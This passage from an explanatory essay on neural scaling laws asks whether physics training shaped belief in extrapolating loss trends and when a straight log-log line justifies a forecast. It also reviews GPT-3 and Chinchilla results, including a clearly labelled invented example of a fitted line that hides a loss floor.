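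The founders think coming from physics made them bolder. Kaplan told Nature and Science Podcast that AI researchers were "very traumatized". Their field had a reputation for promising human-level machines in the 1960s and 1970s and failing to deliver. An "AI winter" followed, a long period of low funding and low expectations, and this history left researchers afraid of crying wolf. Kaplan said that as a physicist he had no such memory and could look at the trend with "fresh eyes". Another founder from physics recalled in the Anthropic conversation that AI researchers seemed to treat ambitious ideas as forbidden, whereas physicists were "very arrogant" and constantly talked in grand schemes.

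This explanation is about boldness and has little to do with method. It is plausible, but an economist or a biologist arriving in the field in 2015 would have had no memory of the AI winter either. Physicists can also respond differently to a startling idea when they have much the same evidence. The founders themselves brought up the debates of 1939, when Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of an atomic bomb because it seemed crazy, while his fellow physicists Leo Szilard and Edward Teller took it seriously because they feared the consequences.

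The conversation also includes a reason for the scaling work that is unrelated to physics training. The work began within OpenAI's safety team, whose members thought that forecasting AI trends was important for getting other people to take both the team and safety seriously. Smooth curves let them make those forecasts.

### The same lines from computer scientists

Researchers at Baidu published scaling laws more than two years before OpenAI did. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models of several sizes on increasingly large subsets of each training set, and for each subset kept the model with the lowest error on unseen data. Once the subsets were large enough for a model to do better than guessing, these errors fell on straight lines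 when plotted against subset size on logarithmic axes.

The exponents ran from about −0.07 to −0.35, so ten times the data removed between 15% and 55% of the error, depending on the problem. Existing theory had suggested exponents of −0.5 or steeper, which would mean a cut of at least 68%. Better model designs moved a line down without noticeably changing its slope. Hestness's group had no explanation for the slopes, and neither did OpenAI's group in 2020.

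Hestness trained as a computer architect, and he and his colleagues were interested in what hardware deep learning would need. In 2019 he and two others from the group extended the lines and estimated that datasets would have to grow by a factor of 33 to 971, depending on the problem, to reach accuracy targets set by experts. People associate this kind of extrapolation with the physicists.

Amodei had left Baidu by 2017, but several members of that year's group, including Greg Diamos and Sharan Narang, had worked with him on *Deep Speech 2*. If the scaling work at Baidu and OpenAI had a common source, Baidu's lab is more likely to be it than a physics department.

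Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues came even closer to the OpenAI result in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which appeared four months before it. They varied model size and the amount of data together, on both images and text, and fitted a formula whose core is

error ≈ a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the size of the model and the other letters are fitted constants. The constant c is a floor, like the one that Henighan and colleagues added to OpenAI's formula a year later. Rosenfeld's group fitted the formula to small models and small datasets, then used it to predict the error of larger ones. He took his doctorate at MIT in electrical engineering and computer science.

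Some people who bet on scaling came from other fields. Sutskever, who Amodei thinks may have been the first to hold the view, has a doctorate in computer science. Clearer Thinking describes him as a co-inventor of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 persuaded Amodei that AI was starting to work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who has used loss data to defend further pretraining, is also a computer scientist. Leopold Aschenbrenner studied economics, mathematics and statistics, and his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* explicitly bases part of its argument on belief in straight lines on a graph. Jack Clark recalls in the Anthropic conversation that in 2014, when he was still a journalist, he plotted yearly results on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, and tried to sell stories about them, but people thought he was mad.

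Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research institute Epoch AI, has a background in mathematics and computer science. He describes his group's long-range projections as "the straight line approach to forecasting", but he and his colleague Yafah Edelman also adjust the line. The compute used for the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Edelman argued that part of this growth came from longer runs, and that developers won't keep lengthening them because they need to ship products. Without that part, she estimated growth at roughly 2.5 to 3 times a year.

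Two people on the usual list are harder to place. Gwern Branwen, whose essay on the scaling hypothesis Amodei cites as an early statement of the view, writes under a pseudonym and so has no public degree to check. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", is a computer scientist, but in 2026 Patel described him to Amodei as "very non-LLM-pilled". Patel paraphrased Sutton as objecting that a system that could learn like a human would not need billions of dollars of data and specially built exercises to master Excel. Sutton thus extrapolates the value of computation without expecting language models to reach the goal.

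### Physicists who drew the opposite lesson

Roberts has as much of a physics background as Kaplan's co-authors, but he expected scaling to run out. He told Sequoia Capital that several things would eventually stop it: a training run might cost more than the world's entire output, manufacturers might be unable to make enough chips, or the machines might cover the surface of the Earth. He thought the economic limit would probably come first. Five tenfold increases would take the price of a $1 billion run to $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. He guessed that scaling would "terminate" within about five years, either because it had succeeded or because further progress needed new ideas, and that the second case might bring another AI winter.

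This is an extrapolation too. Roberts extends the trend in cost until it meets a quantity that cannot grow as fast, and a physicist would find that as natural as extending the trend in loss. He also wanted more data before estimating how quickly models were improving. He had only the interval from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and was waiting for the next model to see whether the pace held.

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in cosmology, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that exponential trends in the physical world always end, and he faults Kurzweil for treating Moore's law almost as a law of nature. Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argue that, because the scaling exponents are small, making language models reliable enough for science would take an impossible amount of compute. Succi has a doctorate in plasma physics, while Coveney is a physical chemist and counts as a physicist only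 in a loose sense.

Many doubters come from outside physics too. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, are probably the best known. The table sorts all these people by the field of their highest degree.

| Training | Extends the trends | Doubts how far they lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics | Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Amodei (biophysics) | Roberts, Becker, Succi, Coveney (physical chemistry) |
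| Other fields | Hestness, Rosenfeld, Sutskever, Pachocki, Aschenbrenner, Sevilla, Sutton (on computation in general) | LeCun, Marcus, Sutton (on language models) |

Every cell in the table has someone in it, so physics training is neither necessary nor sufficient for extending these trends. The table can't show whether the training makes people more likely to extend them, because it includes only people who became well known for their opinions. To find out, one would need to know how many physicists and non-physicists considered the question and what share of each group held each view.

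The 2020 scaling paper offers a slightly better count. Four of its ten authors had physics training, presumably a much larger share than in AI research as a whole. But the four did not come to the subject independently. Amodei brought in Kaplan, an old friend, and Kaplan recalls in the Anthropic conversation that he helped recruit McCandlish. A team that recruits through friendships can end up with many physicists even if physics training led none of them to the idea.

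### Whose recollections survive

Nearly all the testimony about physics comes from people whose bet succeeded. A physicist who lost several years to extending some other promising curve in 2015 isn't invited to tell young founders how he thinks. The Anthropic founders are fairly open about having gambled. One of them says that after seeing a consensus collapse a few times, he learned to make his bet and ignore the crowd, since being right even half the time would contribute a great deal. Amodei told Patel that he had been wrong about most things, and that being right about 10% puts someone ahead of many people.

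They also gave these accounts years after the events. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that his group was "among the first believers" that adding compute would keep improving the models. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled predicting that the trends would hold even when a model cost $10 billion to train, though many people inside and outside OpenAI disagreed. The 2020 paper made more cautious claims about how far its laws could be trusted.

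Amodei has given different accounts of when he became convinced. He told Patel in 2023 that his view formed gradually between 2014 and 2017 and that GPT-1 solidified it in 2018. A few weeks later he told Midha that the moment came with GPT-2 in 2019, when predicting the next word seemed so rich a task that "it just absolutely has to work". In 2026 he told Patel that in 2019 he had thought the odds were about even. These accounts can be reconciled, since a person can be sure that a trend is real but unsure where it leads. The latest is also the least confident, so he hasn't simply exaggerated his early confidence in hindsight. Still, his accounts of when he was convinced vary enough that his memory of why deserves some caution, as does Kaplan's.

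Access to compute is another alternative to the physics explanation. Baidu and OpenAI could afford to train many models at many sizes, and only someone who can pay for the top of the range can see a trend across eight powers of ten. Finding a trend did not strictly require a large budget, however. Kaplan described how Andy Jones, working alone with perhaps a single GPU, found straight lines relating training compute to playing strength in programs that learned the board game Hex. Jones could afford the experiments because he chose a small game. Kaplan used the story as an example of the scientific skill of noticing a very simple trend, and said that too few people had followed it up.

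Surveying a broad sample of researchers about their field of study, computing resources and expectations of AI could separate these explanations better than interviewing founders. Expectations can vary with background. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The aggregate forecast was about 30 years away among those who had taken their first degrees in Asia, and about 74 years away among those who had taken them in North America. Grace and colleagues compared respondents by region, seniority and citations but not by field of study, so their results don't show whether physicists' expectations differ.

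Physics probably affected how Kaplan framed the question. He describes a specific habit, gives an example of using it on colleagues who had been vague, and published work that fits the description. Hestness and Rosenfeld reached the same question from computer science, so physics was not the only route to it. There is less evidence that physics made anyone believe the answer. Amodei believed in scaling before he had measured it carefully, and he credits Baidu, Sutskever and chance. Kaplan needed persuading despite his training, and any newcomer could have the "fresh eyes" he describes.

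The contrast between Baidu and OpenAI is perhaps the best argument that physics training mattered. Both groups had found straight lines, but Baidu's computer architects used theirs to plan hardware, while OpenAI's group, which included physicists, used its lines to justify GPT-3. The physicists' arrogance may explain the difference. But OpenAI had set out from the beginning to build general intelligence, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist, had told Amodei years earlier that the models just want to learn.

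## When does a straight line on a plot justify a forecast?

In his 2025 talk, Kaplan justified extending the scaling trends by pointing to the range of his group's plots, which by 2019 covered many factors of ten in compute, data and model size. Once a pattern has held over such a range, he said, one expects that "it's probably going to continue to be true for a long time further". He trusts some trends over time in the same way and mentioned economic growth as a reliable guide to the future, though he thought it very hard to predict in detail how people would use AI.

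This is an inductive argument from measured cases to unmeasured ones, and it doesn't require knowing why the pattern holds. A rough calculation shows how far the trend might continue. Suppose measurements have reached a random point in the total range, counted in factors of ten, over which the trend holds. There is an even chance that they are still in the first half, so that the trend will continue for at least as many factors of ten as it has already covered. There is an 80% chance that it will continue for at least a quarter as many. The 2020 compute law covered about eight factors of ten, which would give even odds of at least eight more and an 80% chance of at least two more.

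The calculation assumes that nothing is special about the point the measurements have reached. That is doubtful, because laboratories stop measuring where money or training text runs short, and the same shortages may also end the trend. Kaplan's argument also assumes that researchers have identified the right curve. A pattern "has held" if some formula fits the points, but quite different formulas can fit the same points.

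### A good fit can hide a floor

As an invented example, let the true relation between loss and compute be

L = 1 + 2 × C^(−0.1)

so that the irreducible loss is 1. A researcher who doesn't know this measures the loss at five values of C, from 1 to 10,000, and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. The best line is L = 2.96 × C^(−0.056).

| Compute | True loss | Loss on the fitted line | Error of the line |
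| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.96 | −1.3% |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.61 | +0.6% |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.29 | +1.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.02 | +0.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.80 | 1.77 | −1.3% |
| 100,000 (not measured) | 1.63 | 1.56 | −4.5% |
| 1,000,000 (not measured) | 1.50 | 1.37 | −8.7% |
| 100,000,000 (not measured) | 1.32 | 1.06 | −19.4% |

The line fits all five measured points to within about 1.3%, but at C = 100,000,000 it predicts 1.06, while the true value is 1.32. At C = 1,000,000,000 it predicts 0.93, which is impossible because it is below the floor.

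The fit looks good because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In this example, compute grows by a factor of 10,000, but the loss falls only from 3.00 to 1.80, a factor of about 1.7. The floor's share of the loss rises from a third to more than half, which makes the fitted line shallower. Its exponent is 0.056, while the part of the loss that can shrink has an exponent of 0.1.

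The line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which suggests that the data follow a shallow curve. But these errors are only about 1%, about as large as the random variation between runs in the 2020 experiments.

One more measurement would help much more than a closer look at the old ones, because at C = 100,000 the line is already off by 4.5%. But suppose the researcher refits the line to the latest five points after each new run. The exponent drifts from 0.056 to 0.050 to 0.044, and each forecast of the next run is off by only about 4%. The researcher then has a record of fairly good short-range forecasts from a formula that would fail badly if extrapolated far. The warning sign is the steady drift in the exponent.

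Someone who suspected a floor could fit a formula that includes one. This would recover the true curve if the measurements were exact, but it may not if they are noisy and taken far above the floor, as Henighan's team found with language.

### What a mechanism would add

Physicists trust a power law most when they know a mechanism that fixes its exponent. Light from a lamp spreads over a sphere whose area grows as the square of the distance, so its brightness falls as distance to the power −2. The exponent follows from space having three dimensions, so it doesn't need to be fitted to data. The same reasoning shows where the law fails, for example in fog, which absorbs some of the light. Someone who had measured brightness only on clear nights could not learn this from the data.

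Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tried to find such a mechanism for neural networks. Suppose photographs of one face have a million pixels each, but only the two angles of the head and the brightness of the lamp change. Three numbers are then enough to identify each picture, so the pictures lie on a three-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside a million-dimensional space. The dimension of this manifold, here three, is the *intrinsic dimension* of the data, written d.

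Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network divides the manifold into small cells, and that N parameters allow about N cells. If each cell has sides of length s, then N is proportional to s^(−d). Networks of a common type approximate the correct answer within each cell by a flat piece, and a flat piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². The loss grows as the square of the miss, or s⁴. Putting these together gives

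L ∝ N^(−α), with α ≈ 4/d

where L is the part of the loss above any floor. Halving the sides of the cells cuts this loss by a factor of 16, but takes 2^d times as many parameters.

The 2020 exponent for language models, 0.076, would imply a dimension of about 53. In 53 dimensions, halving the sides of the cells takes about 9 × 10^15 times as many parameters, an increase of nearly 16 powers of ten. Sharma and Kaplan expected performance to change smoothly when the cells shrink by a modest factor like two, so the theory offers a reason for Kaplan's long straight lines. It also makes them somewhat less impressive as evidence, because the sides of the cells would have shrunk by only about 23% over the six powers of ten that the parameter law covered.

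To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan measured d separately from α. They treated the numbers in a network's final hidden layer as a point for each input, and compared the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour with the distance to its second nearest. The two distances are almost equal in a space of many dimensions. They used "teacher" networks with random weights and 2 to 19 inputs to generate data, and trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate them. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4/α. The formula also worked well for simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, but the trends on three other image sets were less clear.

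Language did not match: the measured dimension in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was at least 90, not 53. This doesn't contradict the theory, which gives only a lower limit on the exponent, since a network can do better if the data have some simple structure. But that limit is too loose for planning a training run. An exponent of 4/90 would mean that halving the loss takes about six million times as many parameters, while the measured exponent gives about 9,000 times as many.

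Sharma and Kaplan had a possible explanation. When they trained student networks on the sum of two unrelated functions, one with three inputs and one with six, the measured dimension was roughly the total, but the exponent followed the larger part alone. Language might divide into parts in a similar way. They also noticed that the dimension in the first layer of GPT-2 was between 50 and 80, which would have fit the theory well. They decided not to use this figure because they had no good reason to think the first layer was the relevant one, which makes their other results easier to believe.

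A year later, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory to the amount of data. Kaplan was again a co-author. They described two kinds of scaling, each of which can occur with model size or with data, making four regimes in all:

- In *variance-limited* scaling, one resource is scarce and developers add more of the other. The loss approaches a limit set by the scarce resource, and the remaining gap shrinks with an exponent of 1. Doubling the dataset for a tiny model, for instance, halves the gap. For model size, the rule applies to the width of the network.
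- In *resolution-limited* scaling, the other resource is so plentiful that it hardly matters. The exponent is usually below 1 and depends on the data, through the same 1/d relation that Sharma and Kaplan proposed.

Bahri and colleagues found exponents very close to 1 in the variance-limited experiments, across several network designs and datasets. In the resolution-limited experiments, the 4/d formula again worked for student-teacher networks, but they called the relationship on standard image datasets "less clear". The theory therefore works best in the variance-limited case, which is the less useful one to developers because few would keep adding data to a model too small to benefit. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues that resolution-limited scaling is the better guide to future ability because developers have been increasing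 both data and parameters. It lists at least three competing explanations for resolution-limited scaling.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) disputes the division. In the simple linear models it analyses, the exponent for the bottleneck resource always depends on the data and the exponent for the other resource is always 1, so the two kinds of exponent are aspects of the same situation.

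Bahri and colleagues also derived a version of the theory for linear models that resembles Amodei's idea about a long tail of patterns in language. It assumes that when the patterns in the data are ranked by importance, the importance of the pattern at rank i falls as i^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the first D patterns then has a loss equal to the summed importance of the rest, which falls as D^(−α), so a power law in the data produces a power law in the loss. The derivation does not explain why the importance of patterns in text should follow such a regular curve.

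In 2023, after both papers had appeared, Amodei told Patel that scaling was "almost entirely an empirical fact" and that "we still don't have a satisfying explanation for it". He could see why data and parameters should grow together, as a bigger bucket holds more water, but he didn't know why the improvement was so smooth. He mentioned Kaplan's work on dimension as one idea among several. Two years later, *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still called it unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

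Nobody has derived the exponent for language from a separate measurement of text, so forecasts of loss rest mainly on induction. The theory is more useful for showing how a straight line could end. The loss could reach a floor, or, as Sharma and Kaplan suggest, the data manifold could be shaped like a pancake, so thin in some directions that only very large models can resolve its thickness. At that size, the effective dimension would rise and the slope would become shallower. Measurements on smaller models would not reveal this change in advance.

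### Warnings from other power laws

Researchers in many fields have claimed power laws after seeing straight lines on logarithmic plots. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman re-examined 24 of these claims, including those about the sizes of cities, earthquakes and wars. They fitted a power law to each dataset, generated artificial datasets from the fitted law, and checked how often these strayed at least as far from the law as the real data did. They rejected the power law if this happened no more than one time in ten.

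Clauset and colleagues rejected the power law for seven of the 24 datasets, including those for earthquakes, wildfires and personal wealth. The other 17 passed, but for most of them another curve fitted about as well. The log-normal distribution was especially hard to exclude. They found the power law truly convincing in only one case, the frequency of words in English text, which they measured in *Moby Dick*. For almost a dozen datasets, a power law with a cutoff at large values fitted clearly better than one without.

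Their critique applies only partly to neural scaling laws. They studied probability distributions, such as the frequency of cities or earthquakes of each size. The largest ones are rare, so the end of the plot is noisy, and the usual method of drawing a line through a histogram gives biased exponents. A neural scaling law relates two quantities that researchers measure directly. They choose the compute, train the model and record its loss, and they can repeat the run if they doubt the result. Fitting a line to the logarithms of compute and loss is therefore reasonable.

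The advice about rival curves does carry over. Clauset and colleagues call a straight line on logarithmic axes necessary but not sufficient for a power law. They also warn that two formulas that the data can't distinguish may give enormously different answers far outside it, as with forecasts of very large earthquakes. The invented floor above is an example of this problem. When statistics can't decide between two curves, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking which has a plausible mechanism, and for language models that isn't yet known.

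*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more flexible alternative. Its formula joins several power laws smoothly end to end, so a plot with three breaks has four nearly straight segments. Caballero and colleagues report that it extrapolates quite accurately and that a small number of breaks is often enough. They also acknowledge that with enough segments it could fit any smooth curve, so a close fit by itself proves little. A forecaster can use the formula to describe a bend that has begun to show in the data, but not to locate a sharp break beyond the largest model anyone has trained.

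Curves often bend at the small end too. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) reports that many real curves start out flat, while the model is little better than guessing, and only later follow a power law. The simplest formulas can't reproduce that shape. The paper's Bayesian alternative also differs from most existing methods, which estimate one best curve and extend it.

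### How well extended trends have done

The best general evidence for extrapolation comes from the cost of ordinary technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data up to that date, and compared them with the actual costs that followed. Using six years of data for each forecast and horizons of up to 20 years, they produced 6,391 forecasts.

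Their model is a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock. If a cost wanders off an ordinary fitted trend line, the line implies that it will soon return. In a random walk it doesn't return, and next year's change starts from wherever the cost has ended up. Forecast errors therefore build up over time. Farmer and Lafond derived how fast:

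expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and the unit of error is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The τ inside the brackets comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the slope slightly wrong, and it dominates at long horizons. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 shocks after one year, 4.5 after five years and 14 after twenty. With m = 16, the last figure drops to about 7.

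The real errors grew with the horizon in roughly this way, but the squared errors were about twice what the simple formula gives. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that surprises tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress makes the next one likely to be fast too.

The solar panel data covered 33 yearly changes, with costs falling by about 10% a year. Extending this trend from 2013 to 2030 cuts the price by about 80%. Under the model, one standard deviation is a factor of nearly three in either direction, and there is a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. The forecast is useful, but far less certain than it looks when drawn as a single line on a plot.

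Extrapolating a trend can still be better than asking experts. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The cost of coal had shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear power had mostly become more expensive. Anyone who extended those records, even without any theory, would not have expected costs to fall steadily.

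This result may not carry over to AI. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete record, so they could have excluded a technology that improved for a while and then stalled, even though a forecaster at the time would have extended its early trend. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The fastest of the 53 was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by more than half each year. The seven-month doubling of task length that Kaplan cited is faster still, though task length and cost are different kinds of quantity.

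In the study of technology, the closest equivalent of a scaling law is Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power law of the total number of units produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested it with similar hindcasts and found it only slightly better than a plain trend over time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is expected if production grows exponentially, because a power law in production then becomes an exponential trend over time. But Wright's law may be the better guide if production suddenly slows.

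### When the line seems to break

An interviewer asked Kaplan what would convince him that the scaling curve was changing. He found the question hard because he mostly uses scaling laws to check whether training is broken. If a law seems to fail, he said, his first thought is that "we've screwed up AI training in some way". The network's design might be wrong, there might be an unnoticed bottleneck, or the arithmetic might be too imprecise. It would take a lot to convince him that a law had really failed, because apparent failures in the previous five years had so often turned out to be mistakes.

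Kaplan's reaction is sensible because the compute law describes the lowest loss that a developer can reach with a given budget, and there are many ways to do worse. One disappointing model therefore doesn't refute the law. Researchers would have to show that nobody can reach the line, which takes many attempts. But if "good training" simply means training that lands on the line, the law is true by definition and can't be used to forecast anything.

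When an observation seems to contradict an established law, physicists often keep the law and look for another explanation. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's law of gravity, Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. In 2011 an experiment in Italy recorded neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most physicists assumed the measurement was wrong, and the team later traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable.

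The same attitude failed with Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed slightly with Newton's law. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody could confirm that it existed. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity. By then Newton's law had worked over an enormous range of distances and masses, a stronger record than any scaling law has. Le Verrier's defence of Newton was still good science, because other people could test it by looking for Vulcan.

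Kaplan replies that repairs have repeatedly put the results back on the line. If so, it is reasonable to bet that a new failure comes from a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten apparent failures come from mistakes, and that a thorough search finds an existing mistake half the time. After one fruitless search, the chance of a hidden mistake is still 82%. After four, it is 36%, and a fair-minded researcher should suspect the law. Belief in the law is falsifiable as long as failed searches reduce the researcher's confidence in it.

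The reply is weak because outsiders have only Kaplan's word for it. He described no particular failure or repair, and did not say how many problems his colleagues had investigated without finding a cause. How they decided that a repair had worked also matters, because a team that keeps changing its methods until the loss returns to the line, and then stops, will find many successful repairs, some of which may be ordinary improvements that happened to offset a real bend. Better methods can also take the loss below an old line, as DeepMind's 2022 correction to the advice on model size showed, so the line is not a fixed standard.

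The invented floor shows how this could go wrong. At C = 100,000 the researcher expects a loss of 1.56 but gets 1.63. Nothing is wrong with the training, but somebody with Kaplan's habits would start looking for a bug and might waste a lot of time.

Amodei has come closer to describing how scaling could fail. When Patel asked him in 2023 how he would explain a plateau before human-level intelligence, Amodei mentioned shortages of data or compute, which he called practical problems, and an unsuitable architecture. He also imagined a much bigger model that "just wasn't any better", even after its developers had tried every architecture. In that case he would blame the goal of predicting the next word and turn to reinforcement learning, because the words that matter most for writing a difficult program, for instance, may be too rare to have much effect on the average loss.

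A shortage of money or text could stop a laboratory from training larger models, but it would not refute the scaling law. A model that predicted text better without becoming more useful would be evidence against the scaling hypothesis, not the law. To test the law, a laboratory should write down two things before a large run: its formula, including any floor on the loss, and the range of losses it expects on a fixed test text. The run should use at least ten times as much compute as the runs used to fit the formula, and enough fresh text that data is not the bottleneck. If the loss falls well outside the range, the laboratory should look for mistakes. Any proposed repair should have support besides the better loss, such as a numerical fault that engineers can reproduce in a small model, and the next run with the repaired setup should also match the prediction. If several laboratories missed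 in the same direction and their repairs failed these checks, the formula would have failed. If the formula was a pure power law, the most likely reason would be that the loss has a floor.

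## What did 2019 to 2023 confirm about scaling?

The scaling hypothesis combines three claims that should be judged separately: loss will keep falling along the fitted line as compute grows, lower loss will bring broad new abilities, and enough scale will bring human-level ability. Between 2019 and 2023, a few laboratories trained models large enough to test the first two. They also learned that several of them had trained the wrong models because they relied on one number in the 2020 scaling paper.

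### A bad translation and a much bigger model

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, translation was one of its most impressive abilities. A user could type five English sentences with their French translations, then a sixth English sentence, and the model would try to continue in French. The French was terrible, and Amodei, in his conversation with Midha, called it almost worse than swapping each word for its dictionary entry. He and his colleagues still saw the start of an ability that would grow with scale, although some people just saw a bot that translated badly.

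Both reactions fit the evidence. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, and Brown and colleagues report that just 10 megabytes of French remained, so it was surprising that the model could translate at all. But one poor result can't show how fast an ability will improve. The two reactions implied different forecasts for a larger model, which could be tested against GPT-3 a year later.

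Brown and colleagues trained eight GPT-3 models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. The 2020 trend in loss continued for two further powers of ten in compute with "only a slight (if any) departure". The same laboratory had identified the trend and extended it, but the result was not guaranteed.

The translations improved too. BLEU scores measure a machine translation's overlap with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. After seeing 64 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French to English, compared with 34.9 for the best earlier system trained without paired translations. From English to French, it scored 32.6, well below the 45.6 of the best system trained on paired translations. Scale doesn't account for all of the improvement, because this time OpenAI had included other languages in the training text, where they made up 7%.

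GPT-3's results also contradicted an early objection to scaling, which was based on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. In 2020 Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling the size of the best model had recently added only 1.5 points on the test, and concluded that expanding hardware and data "is not the path forward". They had extrapolated from two models, and they were wrong, since GPT-3 beat the previous best score of 68% by 8 points with no examples and by 18 points with some. However, part of the 18-point gain came from the examples, which let the model infer that the answer had to be a single word.

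GPT-3 failed at many other tasks. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and it couldn't reverse the letters of a word. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese would melt in the fridge. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that GPT-3 beat specially trained systems on some tasks but not on others, such as the SuperGLUE set of language tests.

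GPT-3's makers also had not known which abilities would appear. Amodei told Midha that he was really surprised when it wrote simple Python programs, since Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the training text and nobody had made an effort to include it. People at the time easily confused this kind of progress with the trend in loss. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion of GPT-3, records one participant's remark that the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Loss had behaved that way, and capabilities had improved broadly and, on average, smoothly, but no law had predicted that GPT-3 would be able to write Python.

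### Chinchilla and the better recipe

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether laboratories were right to keep enlarging their models while the amount of text stayed at about 300 billion tokens. They worked at DeepMind, and they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best split between size and text in three ways:

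- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small can't absorb the text, and one that is too large sees too little of it, so a plot of loss against size forms a valley. The bottom of the valley marks the best size.
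- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs.

The best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46 by these three methods, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found C^0.73 in 2020. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow about equally, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should use a model about 3.2 times as large and about 3.2 times as much text. The gap between the two results widens as compute grows, and after a thousandfold increase the 2020 exponent gives a model about five times as large as an exponent of 0.50 does.

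The fitted formula was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the irreducible loss of text, which Henighan's team had been unable to find. It is very close to the 1.7 that Kaplan's team had guessed from their crossing lines. This is probably a coincidence, since the two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training text.

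Putting four large models into the formula, with its constants at full precision, shows what had gone wrong:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total with the floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.97 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.04 | 0.23 | 1.96 |
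| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.92 |

These are only estimates for models trained on different text, but the pattern is clear. From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, developers tripled model size, which removed about 0.02 from a term that was already small, and did not reduce the larger term. For Gopher, making the model 1% smaller would have added about 0.0002 to the loss, and using the saved compute for 1% more text would have removed about 0.0006. The best split of compute between model size and text is where these two effects cancel.

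The same formula implies that DeepMind could have reached Gopher's loss with about a third of the compute by training a 23-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens. For Megatron-Turing NLG, the figure is about a fifth. These laboratories had followed the 2020 paper's general advice, if not its exact formula.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula before relying on it. For a compute budget of 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 formula gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. They then used as much compute as Gopher had taken to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text.

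Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another broad collection, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on four. It also had lower loss on every part of a large test collection of text.

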